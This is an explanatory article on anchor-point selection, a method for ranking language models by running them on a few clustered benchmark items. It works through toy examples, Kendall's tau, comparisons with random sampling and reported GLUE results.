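# Anchor-point selection: ranking many language models from a few evaluation items

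## What anchor points are and how a shortened benchmark is judged

Anchor-point selection is a method for ranking language models on a benchmark without running them on all of it. A benchmark is a fixed collection of items (questions or tasks), and each model gets a score on each item, most often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The method uses the item-by-item results of already tested models to pick a few items, called anchor points, each representing a group of items on which models behave alike. New models then answer only the anchor points. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and found that 1 to 30 well-chosen items usually ranked models better than the same number of randomly chosen items.

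Benchmark results can be arranged in a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Filling it means running every model on every item. Vivek and colleagues estimated that a typical benchmark in 2023 had around 100,000 items, with 1,000 to 10,000 for each task. Filling even one row can be expensive. In June 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, at a cost of about $2,200.

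The number of rows grows too, because developers compare far more than finished models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) describes a researcher who would like to test every checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) on dozens of benchmarks. After training, the researcher may also want to vary the prompt format, the sampling settings or the number of worked examples in the prompt, and each variant adds a row. The Pythia project, which released open models for studying training, published 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models. That makes 2,464 rows, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

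A source model is one that has a complete row in the matrix and whose results help to choose the anchors. A target model is one that still needs a rank and answers only the selected items. Those items together form the anchor set, however they were chosen. Many papers call it a "coreset" or "micro-benchmark" instead. In benchmarks where one AI model judges the answers of others, "anchor" has an unrelated meaning. It is the single reference model against which the judge compares all the rest, as in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026).

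### The procedure

1. Collect the source models' scores on every item.
2. Use those scores to choose the anchor set.
3. Run each target model on the anchor set and nothing else.
4. Turn its few answers into one number, an estimate of its full-benchmark score or at least a stand-in for it.
5. Sort the target models by that number.

Bowyer and colleagues reduce shortening a benchmark to two choices. The first is which n of the benchmark's N items to keep. The second is which function to use to predict a model's average score over all N items from its scores on those n. Methods differ in one choice or the other, and a good subset does not guarantee a good prediction function.

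A toy matrix with six items shows the original version of both. A dash marks an item that the model never sees.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source P | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Source Q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Target T | 1 | – | – | – | 0 | – |
| Target U | 0 | – | – | – | 1 | – |

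Each source model answers items 1 to 4 either all correctly or all incorrectly, and the same is true of items 5 and 6. Two anchors are therefore enough, such as items 1 and 5. Item 1 represents four of the six items, so its cluster weight (the share of the benchmark it represents) is 4/6, and the weight of item 5 is 2/6. Target T answers only item 1 correctly, and target U only item 5. T therefore scores 4/6 × 1 + 2/6 × 0 = 0.67 and ranks above U, which scores 0.33. A plain average of the two answers would tie them at 0.5.

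The risk lies in the items marked with dashes. T's score assumes that T would have answered items 2, 3 and 4 correctly, because the source models always got them right when they got item 1 right. If T would fail item 3, its two answers won't reveal it. Real matrices are also less tidy than this one. Pairs of items agree across models to varying degrees, so Vivek and colleagues need a clustering algorithm to group the items.

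### What the method saves

Anchor points reduce the number of answers needed from each target model. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, the anchor set has 30, and there are 10 source models, the fewest that Vivek and colleagues recommend in practice. The source models answer every item once, for a total of 10,000 answers. Each target model then answers 30 items instead of 1,000, which saves 970 answers. If the source runs must also be paid for, at the same price per answer, the method saves money only from the eleventh target model on.

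The source runs are often cheaper than that, or free. Vivek and colleagues have in mind open models on the researcher's own machines as sources and expensive commercial models as targets. Public leaderboards also sometimes publish item-level results, and Bowyer and colleagues took the scores of 448 models on seven benchmarks from one of them. For a benchmark that nobody has run yet, though, a team has to pay for the source runs once. If it has only three models to compare, it would do better to test them in full or draw items at random.

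Anchor-point selection assumes that every item already has a correct answer or some other way of being scored, so it does not save labels. Active testing, an older line of work, starts with many unlabelled items and picks the ones worth sending to human annotators. It also usually picks items for one particular model, whereas an anchor set is chosen before any target model arrives and then used for all of them. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, likewise separate the cost of collecting and annotating data from the cost of running models on it. Researchers are still working on both problems. Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), in *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, choose items to save human judges' time when people must evaluate the text that models write.

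### Where the idea came from

The idea behind anchor points began on the labelling side of that divide. In *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (2021), Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues fitted an item response theory (IRT) model to the response matrix of SQuAD 2.0, a test of answering questions about short passages. The matrix held 1.9 million scored answers, from 161 models on 11,873 items. IRT is a statistical method from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability, here a model's, and on properties of the item such as its difficulty.

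IRT puts ability and difficulty on the same scale, which helps explain why some items are close to useless for ranking. Rodriguez and colleagues imagine a benchmark in which a third of the items have difficulty between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. The current leader has ability 4. A challenger with ability 5 is better, but both will get most of the easy and medium items right and most of the hard ones wrong. The challenger will not reliably overtake the leader until its ability passes 6. Adding a few items of difficulty 4 or 5 would separate the two much more quickly than adding more items of the same three kinds.

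They set aside a fifth of the models as newcomers and asked which items an annotator should label first to rank those models. They compared several ways of choosing items, with random choice as the baseline. At each sample size, they checked how well the resulting ranking matched the ranking on the full set.

Vivek and colleagues kept this experimental frame and changed the goal. They argued that labels were by then plentiful and that running every model on every item had become the burden. They also objected to picking the items that best distinguish models, because this tends to leave out very easy and very hard items, so the subset no longer resembles the benchmark. They intended their anchors primarily to represent the benchmark, and they report that anchors chosen this way can also distinguish models. The paper came out in September 2023, and they presented it in March 2024 at the European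 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

### Two yardsticks

There are two common ways to say how well a shortened benchmark did, and they can disagree.

Score error is the absolute gap between a model's estimated score and its true score on the full benchmark. Zhang and colleagues call its average over all target models the "estimation gap". If a model scores 70% on the full benchmark but is estimated at 66% from the anchor set, the score error is 4 points.

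Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. Without ties, it is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for reversed ones, and averages 0 for a random ranking.

Suppose four models have the full-benchmark scores below, and two different anchor sets give these estimates.

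| Model | Full benchmark | Anchor set X | Anchor set Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 79% | 70% |
| B | 70% | 68% | 60% |
| C | 68% | 70% | 58% |
| D | 50% | 51% | 40% |

Four models make six pairs. Set X wrongly ranks C ahead of B but orders the other five pairs correctly, so its tau is (5 - 1)/6 = 0.67. The share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + tau)/2, which is 83% for Set X. Set Y orders all six pairs correctly, so its tau is 1.

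Judging the sets by score error reverses the result, because set X's estimates are off by 1.5 points on average and set Y's by 10. Set X is better for publishing an accuracy figure, while set Y is better for choosing which checkpoint to keep. An error that is the same for every model doesn't change their ranking.

The original anchor score also has to be judged by tau because it is on a different scale from accuracy. Vivek and colleagues average the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, whereas the benchmark counts right and wrong answers. They claim only that their score should rise and fall with accuracy. One of their examples uses SST-2, a set of 872 film-review sentences that models must classify as positive or negative. Three anchors, with weights of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.05, gave a tau of 0.68 with the full ranking. This means that 84% of pairs were in the right order and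 roughly one in six was reversed. Three sentences drawn at random put 67% of pairs in the right order. The example is hand-picked and is mainly useful for showing what a given tau means.

Tau also has a weakness, which is that it counts a swap between two nearly equal models as heavily as a swap between the best and the worst. The same anchor set can therefore get a high tau on a widely spread group of models and a low one on a group of close competitors. A later measure, the minimum detectable ability difference (MDAD), addresses this by measuring how far apart two models must be before a small set orders them reliably.

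### The rival: random sampling

Random sampling means drawing n items at random, running the target models on them and averaging each model's scores. It needs no source models or clustering, and it doesn't assume that new models resemble old ones. Any method of choosing anchors has to beat random sampling at the same number of items by enough to justify running the source models.

Random sampling is a stronger baseline than it looks. Zhang and colleagues note that the error of a random sample of n items shrinks in proportion to 1 over the square root of n. For a model that gets half the benchmark right, the typical error (one standard deviation) is about 9 points with 30 items, 5 points with 100 and 1.6 points with 1,000. When the sample is a small part of the benchmark, the benchmark's total length hardly matters, so 100 items drawn from 100,000 do nearly as well as 100 drawn from 2,000.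 Sampling error also affects rankings less than individual scores if all target models answer the same items, since an unusually hard sample tends to lower every model's score.

The error of a random sample shrinks only with the square root of its size, so halving the error takes four times as many items, and a sample of 10 or 20 items is very noisy. Vivek and colleagues made their comparison in this range, computing tau for anchor sets of every size from 1 to 30. They plotted tau against size and divided the area under the curve by the largest area possible. The result is roughly the average tau over those thirty sizes. A value of 1 would mean a perfect ranking at every size, even from a single item.

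The experiment used six tasks from GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tests that includes SST-2. The pool held 87 combinations of a model and a prompt. In each run, 10 combinations drawn at random served as sources and the other 77 were ranked. Averaged over 100 runs, weighted anchor points reached an area of 0.612 and random sampling 0.528. The conversion from tau to pairs is linear, so it also applies to averages. Ignoring ties, weighted anchor points put about 81% of pairs in the right order, and random sampling about 76%.

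The gain is real but moderate, and it varied by task. On MRPC, where models decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, the anchors raised the area from 0.687 to 0.726. On QNLI, where they decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the area rose more, from 0.321 to 0.439, but more than a quarter of model pairs were still in the wrong order. The measure favours methods that do well on tiny sets, because it counts a one-item set as much as a 30-item set and ignores larger sets. Anchor points had their largest advantage on the smallest sets.

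## Why answers to a few items predict answers to the rest

Real items rarely agree as neatly as those in the toy matrix, but Vivek and colleagues found a looser version of the pattern in all six GLUE tasks. A model that is more confident than others on one item, meaning that it gives the correct answer a higher probability, tends to be more confident on many other items too.

One example is a pair of items from QQP, a GLUE task in which models decide whether two questions mean the same thing. A plot shows each of the 87 model-prompt combinations as a dot, with confidence on the first item on the horizontal axis and confidence on the second on the vertical axis. The dots follow a rising line, so a new model's confidence on the first item gives a fair estimate of its confidence on the second.

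This correlation is computed across models, so it compares two columns of the response matrix, with one pair of numbers per model. A correlation across items would compare two rows instead, and would measure whether the same items are hard for both models. Two items can correlate strongly across models even if one is much harder than the other, as long as the models that do better on the first also do better on the second.

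### Why confidences go through the logit transform

Before computing correlations, Vivek and colleagues convert each confidence p to its logit, log(p/(1 - p)). Confidences of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 become logits of 0, about 2.2 and about 4.6. Logits have no upper or lower limit, whereas confidence must stay between 0 and 1, so a straight-line relation between two items' confidences has to bend near the ends. Four invented models illustrate the difference.

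| Model | Confidence, item 1 | Confidence, item 2 | Logit, item 1 | Logit, item 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.02 | -2 | -4 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0 | -2 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.88 | 4 | 2 |

Item 2 is 2 logits harder than item 1 for every model, so the two items' logits have a correlation of exactly 1 across models. The raw confidences have a correlation of 0.92, and the best-fitting straight line through them predicts an impossible confidence of -0.08 for model A on item 2. On the logit scale, a new model with a confidence of 0.73 on item 1 (logit 1) should have a logit of -1 on item 2, which is a confidence of 0.27.

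Item response theory uses the same scale. In its simplest form, the logit of a model's chance of success on an item is the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. If this formula held exactly, every pair of items would look like the pair in the table, and one anchor with exact confidences would rank all the models. Real correlations vary between pairs, so one anchor is not enough.

Many current models don't provide these probabilities. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, note that some commercial interfaces hide them. Some reasoning models also generate intermediate steps before they answer, so the answer's probability can't be read directly after the prompt. Researchers then have only right-or-wrong scores, which they have to compare directly because the logits of those scores are infinite.

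That loses information. Suppose 90% of models solve an easy item, 10% solve a hard one, and every model that solves the hard item also solves the easy one. A single ability explains this pattern, yet scores on the two items correlate at only 0.11.

### How few dimensions the matrix has

If many columns are strongly correlated, a much smaller set of numbers can approximate the whole matrix. A matrix has rank r if r numbers per model and r numbers per item are enough to rebuild every entry, by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. Real matrices never fit exactly, so in practice we look for the smallest r that keeps the error acceptably low.

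Vivek and colleagues tried this on the confidences of 27 fine-tuned models (trained further on examples of the task) and 60 pairings of a generative model with a prompt. Rank 2 was enough for SST-2 and for RTE, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another. QQP, QNLI and MNLI (a larger dataset similar to RTE) needed rank 3, and MRPC needed rank 7. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1. For QQP, this meant storing about 18,000 numbers instead of 522,000.

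Even with an average error of 0.09, many individual predictions can still be wrong. A good low-rank fit is also partly due to some items being easy for nearly every model, which doesn't help with ranking. A stricter test is to subtract each item's average score first and examine what remains.

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) did this for 22 benchmarks, using right-or-wrong scores. Their measure, effective dimensionality, is 1 if all the remaining variation lies along one axis and K if it is spread equally across K axes. Four of their results follow.

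| Benchmark | Subject | Items × models | Effective dimensionality | Variation on first axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | calling software functions | 1,000 × 109 | 1.5 | 81% |
| MMLU-Pro | academic knowledge | 12,257 × 47 | 6.8 | 36% |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing bugs in real code | 500 × 134 | 7.9 | 34% |
| BigCodeBench-complete | practical programming | 1,140 × 153 | 28.9 | 17% |

A matrix of random scores the size of SWE-bench Verified's would score about 106 on this measure, so even 7.9 indicates a great deal of structure. The figures are also upper bounds, because right-or-wrong scores inflate the measure. Sha and Zhao estimate that they roughly double it, and on BigCodeBench only eight or nine dimensions stood out from chance. Still, 93% of BigCodeBench's item pairs had correlations between −0.3 and 0.3. One answer there carries little information about most others, so the benchmark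 should be much harder to summarise with anchor points than BFCL.

Other researchers model the logits as low-rank from the start. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (2026) predicts the logit of a right answer as the dot product of a short vector for the model and another for the item. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) fits a model of this kind with three factors to 5,055 models and 858 items from six benchmarks. Three factors were chosen because the result stayed stable and interpretable across random splits of the data.

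The factors can be strongly correlated. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to physics. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used the answers of 1,000 models to estimate separate abilities for the science and non-science subjects. The two abilities correlated at 0.965, so models differ on MMLU mostly in general strength.

### Blocks of similar items

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SparseEval*, looked for groups of items directly, using the right-or-wrong scores of about 5,000 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU. They coded a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as -1, then computed the cosine similarity between the scores for every pair of items. This similarity equals the share of models that got both items right or both wrong, minus the share that got only one right. They then sorted the items into five clusters. Items in the same cluster tended to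 have high similarity, but items in different clusters were often similar too.

Some of this similarity only reflects shared difficulty. If 90% of models get each of two unrelated items right, the items will agree on 82% of models by chance (81% both right, 1% both wrong), for a similarity of 0.64. Their correlation would be zero, because correlation subtracts each item's average. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) documents the same problem in comparisons between models. Models that seemed similar were often just failing the same hard questions, and the correlations between them shrank sharply once the analysis accounted for difficulty.

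The blocks suggest that the benchmarks contain redundant items, but they are poorer evidence that those items fall into five natural kinds. The blocks were also weaker on MMLU, where Zhang, Guo and colleagues found that their selection algorithm could do as well starting from random items as from cluster centres.

### Anchor point maps

An anchor point map shows which items behave alike. Vivek and colleagues correlate every pair of items across the source models and subtract each correlation from 1 to get a distance. Standard software then places the items in two dimensions, preserving these distances as well as possible. Each dot is an item, and nearby dots are items on which the same source models tended to do well or badly. Colouring the dots by one model's confidence can show its weak areas as patches.

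The map helps predict a new model's answers only if that model also performs similarly on items that are close together on the map. In one test, researchers used 60 source models to position the SST-2 sentences, then ran Falcon-7B, an open model that was not among the 60, on 30 anchors. They used those 30 answers to estimate Falcon-7B's confidence on the other 842 sentences, with an average error of 0.09. The class implied by the estimate matched the model's own choice 92% of the time.

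A map can also show that models have different weaknesses. On 1,000 QQP items, a fine-tuned model called DeBERTa was more accurate overall than OpenAI's text-davinci-003, but it failed in one region where the OpenAI model was mostly right. Estimates from the same 30 anchors reflected both patterns, matching 89% of DeBERTa's answers and 76% of text-davinci-003's. The estimates were much worse for an older OpenAI model, text-curie-001, whose right and wrong answers were scattered across the map. They matched its answers only 54% of the time, when random guessing between the task's two possible answers would match about 50%.

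### Why similar wording is a poor guide

Grouping items by text similarity takes less computation because it needs no source models, but it produced a worse ranking than random sampling when Vivek and colleagues tried it on GLUE. They clustered the items with a general-purpose embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. The average area under the tau curve was 0.327, compared with 0.528 for random sampling.

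A map of six MMLU subjects, built from 14 models, suggests why answers to a few items predict answers to the rest. About 60% of the ten nearest neighbours of a high-school physics question were also high-school physics questions, so subject matter has some influence. But high-school and college physics questions were often not neighbours, although those two subjects shared more vocabulary than any other pair (21%). A college chemistry question was as likely to have a clinical knowledge question for a neighbour as another chemistry question. With only 14 models, some of these neighbours will be due to chance.

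Zhong, Yi and Ye (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Efficient Evaluation of Large Language Models via Collaborative Filtering*. They clustered the items of 187 tasks twice, once by the past results of 21 older models and once by text embedding, and kept everything else the same. For 11 newer models, the average score error was 0.035 with past results and 0.210 with text. On one MMLU task, they also checked pairs of items that were nearest neighbours by text, and saw no clear relation between how close the items were in wording and in results.

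However, selecting items by text similarity can work better than selecting them by model responses when there are few models to learn from. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had results from only 18 frontier models, spread over 35 recent benchmarks. With 80 items, selection by text gave an average relative score error of 5.0%, compared with 8.4% for random sampling and 14.1% for the same selection rule using similarities learned from model responses. Similarities learned from different subsets of the models often disagreed, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.92 depending on the benchmark, whereas text similarity does not depend on which models are available.

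The two findings are compatible. Models' answers to an item are a better guide than its text to how models will answer other items, but this approach needs results from enough models, so text may be the safer choice for a new benchmark with few results. The type of question may also matter. On the six MMLU subjects, the best of four text-based methods slightly beat random sampling (an average area of 0.406 against 0.378), while the other three did worse. Vivek and colleagues suggest from this one success that wording may be more informative when questions mainly test knowledge, but they still call text-based methods inconsistent.

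Items can also behave similarly without testing a shared skill. *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the scores of 1,348 models to map 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Within several tasks, the items split into groups by their correct answer. On the Web of Lies task, BgGPT got all 122 items with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, while Hebrew-Gemma did the reverse.

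An anchor set has to account for this pattern, because a habit of answering "Yes" also affects the full-benchmark score. If the correct answer to every anchor for this task were "Yes", BgGPT would appear perfect, though it scored 49% on the task. But the pattern will not hold for a new model that lacks the habit.

### Where the pattern breaks down

Negative correlations between items are less reliable for prediction than positive ones. Vivek and colleagues took pairs of items whose correlation among the source models was above 0.8 or below −0.8, and used the trend to predict target models' confidence. The errors were larger for negative correlations, where models more confident on one item are less confident on the other. They suspect that this pattern reflects a weakness of particular models, which stronger models don't share. Their clustering objective favours strong positive correlations,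 so it mostly avoids such pairs.

A single disputed label can produce negative correlations. In a sample of 50 SST-2 sentences, nearly all correlations between sentences were positive except those involving one sentence, whose writer roots for two characters but wonders if the feeling is "an emotion closer to pity". The benchmark labels the sentence's sentiment positive. Prompted models that were more confident on other sentences tended to be less confident in that label, while fine-tuned models showed no trend. A correlation learned from one group would therefore be misleading for the other.

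Knowing one obscure fact is little help with the next. MMLU's Global Facts subject asks, for instance, what percentage of American 13- to 15-year-olds reported being bullied in 2015, and Vivek and colleagues suspect that many of the subject's answers are rare in training data. With seven source models and seven targets, weighted anchor points reached an area of 0.151 on this subject, well below the 0.251 of random sampling.

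With only seven models, chance correlations could explain much of the poor result. The choice of items may not be the main cause, since random items scored by confidence, as the anchors were, reached only 0.116. On this subject, confidence seems to have been a worse signal than the number of right answers.

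## The original method of choosing anchors by clustering

Most items correlate with some other items, so the aim is to find a few that correlate well with all the rest. Vivek and colleagues do this by clustering. They divide the benchmark into as many groups as they want anchors and keep the most central item of each group. They propose either taking a weighted average of a target model's answers to the anchors or using those answers in a set of small regressions to predict its answers to every other item.

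### From correlations to clusters

The selection has five steps.

1. Take each source model's confidence in the correct answer to each item and convert it to a logit.
2. For every pair of items, compute the correlation between their logits across the source models.
3. Subtract each correlation from 1 to get a distance. Items that rise and fall together perfectly are at distance 0, unrelated items at distance 1, and perfectly opposed items at distance 2.
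4. Choose B items so that the total distance from every item to its nearest chosen item is as small as possible. These are the anchor points.
5. Assign every item to its nearest anchor, which gives the cluster weights. Each anchor counts as a member of its own cluster.

Call the anchors a₁ to a_B, let Qₖ be the items assigned to anchor aₖ, and let r be the correlation between two items. The objective in step 4 is then:

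minimise Σₖ Σ_(j in Qₖ) [1 − r(aₖ, j)]

Statisticians know this as the K-medoids problem. A medoid is the member of a group with the smallest total distance to the other members. The better-known K-means algorithm represents a group by the average of its members, but an average of several questions can't be given to a model. If the benchmark has no labels, Vivek and colleagues suggest computing a separate correlation for the probability of each possible answer and averaging the results.

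A small example shows the whole calculation. Five source models, A to E, have these logits on six items.

| Item | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | -2 | -1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | -1 | -2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | -2 | 2 | -1 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | -2 | 1 | -1 | 0 |

Every model is 1 logit more confident on item 2 than on item 1, so those two items have a correlation of 1. Items 3 and 4 each swap one pair of neighbouring models, which lowers their correlation with item 1 to 0.9. Items 5 and 6 order the models quite differently. The distances are as follows.

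| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Item 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Item 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Item 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Item 5 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Item 6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Six items allow only 15 possible pairs of anchors, so we could check them all. That isn't feasible for a real benchmark: the 872 sentences of SST-2 allow more than 10²² sets of ten. Vivek and colleagues therefore use Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), an algorithm that builds a reasonable set one item at a time and then improves it by swapping. On the example it runs like this:

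- The best single anchor is item 4, with a total distance of 2.1 to the other items.
- Adding item 5 reduces the total most, to 0.5. (Item 6 would do equally well.)
- Swapping item 4 for item 1 reduces the total to 0.3.
- No further swap lowers the total, so PAM stops with items 1 and 5.

Item 1 represents items 1 to 4 and item 5 represents items 5 and 6, so the cluster weights are 4/6 and 2/6.

Anchor sets of different sizes don't have to overlap. Item 4 is the best single anchor but isn't in the best pair. A team that has already run its models on 10 anchors and wants to move to 20 may find that few of the first 10 are in the larger set.

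The best set may not be unique either. Here, item 2 could replace item 1, and item 6 could replace item 5, without changing the total distance. With so many sets nearly tied, a different sample of source models can produce very different anchors. Bowyer and colleagues saw this with their own version of the method on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The anchors varied so much between samples of source models that the predicted scores fell into two separate bands.

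PAM needs the distance between every pair of items, which means about 380,000 correlations for SST-2 and 18 million for a benchmark of 6,000 items. Vivek and colleagues list this as a limitation for huge datasets. The K-medoids routine in scikit-learn-extra (*Source code for sklearn_extra.cluster._k_medoids*) accepts a ready-made distance matrix and offers both PAM and a faster, less accurate alternative. At ordinary benchmark sizes, the computation is trivial compared with running a language model. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, timed a full trial on MMLU-Pro with 300 source models. Anchor points took about 8 seconds, random sampling took 3.5, and a method that fits an IRT model took 165.

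### The weighted score

For a target model m, let p_m(aₖ) be its confidence in the correct answer to anchor aₖ. With N items in the benchmark, the anchor point weighted score is:

score(m) = (1/N) Σₖ |Qₖ| × p_m(aₖ)

where |Qₖ| is the number of items in the cluster. The formula uses the confidence itself, since the logit was only needed for the correlations. Here are two target models in the example.

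| Target | Confidence on item 1 | Confidence on item 5 | Weighted score | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Y | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

X leads on the weighted score because it does well on the kind of item that makes up two thirds of the benchmark. Y would lead on the plain mean.

An anchor's cluster weight reflects how many items it represents but not how well it represents them. With a single anchor, item 4 would have a weight of 1, although its correlation is only 0.2 with item 5 and 0.1 with item 6. Every item must belong to a cluster, even if it resembles nothing else in the benchmark.

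The weights can also become very uneven. When Yauney and colleagues chose 10 anchors from MMLU-Pro, the clusters were fairly similar in size. With 1,000 anchors, 47% of the clusters held a single item, while the largest tenth held half of all the items. About 100 answers therefore determined half of the score, and each of the other 900 had little influence. Yauney and colleagues suspect this is why the method does poorly with large anchor sets.

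### The anchor point predictor

The second technique, the anchor point predictor, estimates the target model's confidence on every item that it hasn't seen. For each untested item j, it fits a straight line through the source models' logits on that item and on one anchor a:

logit p(j) ≈ slope × logit p(a) + intercept

The method then uses a target model's logit on the anchor to estimate its logit on item j, and converts the estimate back to a confidence. In the example, the line for item 2 has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1. The lines for items 3 and 4 on item 1, and for item 6 on item 5, all have a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of 0. These lines give the following results for X and Y.

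| Item | How obtained | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tested | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | from item 1 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 3 | from item 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 4 | from item 1 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 5 | tested | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 6 | from item 5 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

We can estimate any score the benchmark reports from a full row like this. Suppose each item has two possible answers, so a confidence above 0.5 in the correct answer means the model gets the item right. Then X gets four of six right (67%) and Y gets all six (100%), so Y ranks first, whereas the weighted score ranked X first.

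The two differ because the benchmark counts right answers, whereas the weighted score averages confidence. Y's confidence is never very high, but it always picks the right answer. X has higher confidence on most items and is wrong on the rest. Even averaging confidence over the whole benchmark would rank X above Y (0.65 against 0.63, using the estimates in the table). This limits how well the weighted score can match the benchmark's ranking, however many anchors it uses. Vivek and colleagues point out that the predictor doesn't have this limit.

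In the published pseudocode, the predictor fits a line from each anchor to each untested item and keeps, for each item, the anchor with the smallest residual error. This is the anchor with the strongest correlation, whether positive or negative. The clustering objective, however, ranks a weak positive correlation above a strong negative one. The predictor can therefore rely on negative trends, which carry over to new models less well.

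Vivek and colleagues also tested the item-level estimates on GLUE, with 10 source models and 10 anchors. The class implied by these estimates matched the target model's choice on 80% of items, averaged over the six tasks. Predictions made by averaging the source models' confidences, without running the target, matched on 60%.

A much simpler approach did almost as well as the predictor. It ran the target on 10 random items, found the source model with the most similar confidences, and copied that model's answers to all other items. The copied answers matched the target's on 79% of items. Ten answers may mostly show which known model a new model resembles. With 100 anchors, the predictor reached only 81%, and the results still varied widely between target models.

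### Ranking 77 models on GLUE

The main experiment used 87 model-prompt combinations, which came from 27 fine-tuned models related to BERT, a 2018 model that reads text but isn't built to generate it, and 20 generative models with three prompts per task. It had 10 random sources, 77 targets and 100 runs, and also tested the predictor and clusters of text embeddings. The figures below are areas under the tau curve for sets of 1 to 30 items, averaged over the runs.

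| Task | Items | Random, right answers | Random, confidence | Clusters of fine-tuned text embeddings | Anchors, weighted score | Anchors, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.757 | 0.727 |
| QQP | 6,000 | 0.669 | 0.678 | 0.766 | 0.756 | 0.701 |
| RTE | 277 | 0.366 | 0.308 | 0.354 | 0.483 | 0.462 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.321 | 0.331 | 0.127 | 0.439 | 0.303 |
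| MRPC | 408 | 0.687 | 0.679 | 0.641 | 0.726 | 0.716 |
| MNLI | 6,000 | 0.438 | 0.433 | 0.523 | 0.544 | 0.517 |
| Average | | 0.528 | 0.522 | 0.523 | 0.612 | 0.571 |

Ignoring ties, the predictor ordered about 79% of model pairs correctly, compared with 81% for the weighted score and 76% for random sampling.

The column for random items scored by confidence controls for confidence being more informative than a right-or-wrong mark. Across the full pool, random sampling did no better with confidence than with right-or-wrong marks (0.522 against 0.528), so the advantage of anchor points must come from the choice of items and their weights. The published tables don't include anchors averaged with equal weights, which would have separated the effects of the two.

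Clustering by text did no better than random sampling on average, even with embeddings from a BERT model trained on the task. Those embeddings did very well on some tasks, beating the weighted score on QQP, but very badly on QNLI. A team choosing items for a new task couldn't tell in advance how well clustering by text would work.

Vivek and colleagues repeated the test within each family of models, taking sources and targets from the same group.

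| Group | Sources | Targets | Random | Weighted score | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT-type models | 10 | 17 | 0.530 | 0.699 | 0.626 |
| Generative models without instruction training | 10 | 20 | 0.300 | 0.410 | 0.535 |
| Generative models with instruction training | 5 | 10 | 0.529 | 0.696 | 0.656 |
| OpenAI models | 5 | 10 | 0.503 | 0.570 | 0.535 |

Among the BERT-type models, confidence did help by itself. Random items scored by confidence reached 0.609, nearly halfway from 0.530 to 0.699. The weighted score still beat random sampling (0.573 against 0.502) when all the sources were free, open models and all the targets came from OpenAI.

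Vivek and colleagues report that the weighted score beat random sampling in 29 of the 30 combinations of task and group, counting the full pool as a fifth group. The exception is RTE with OpenAI models, where the table gives an area of −0.378. The minus sign may be a misprint, because the group's reported average of 0.570 is only right if the figure is +0.378. In that case, the weighted score beat random sampling in all 30 combinations.

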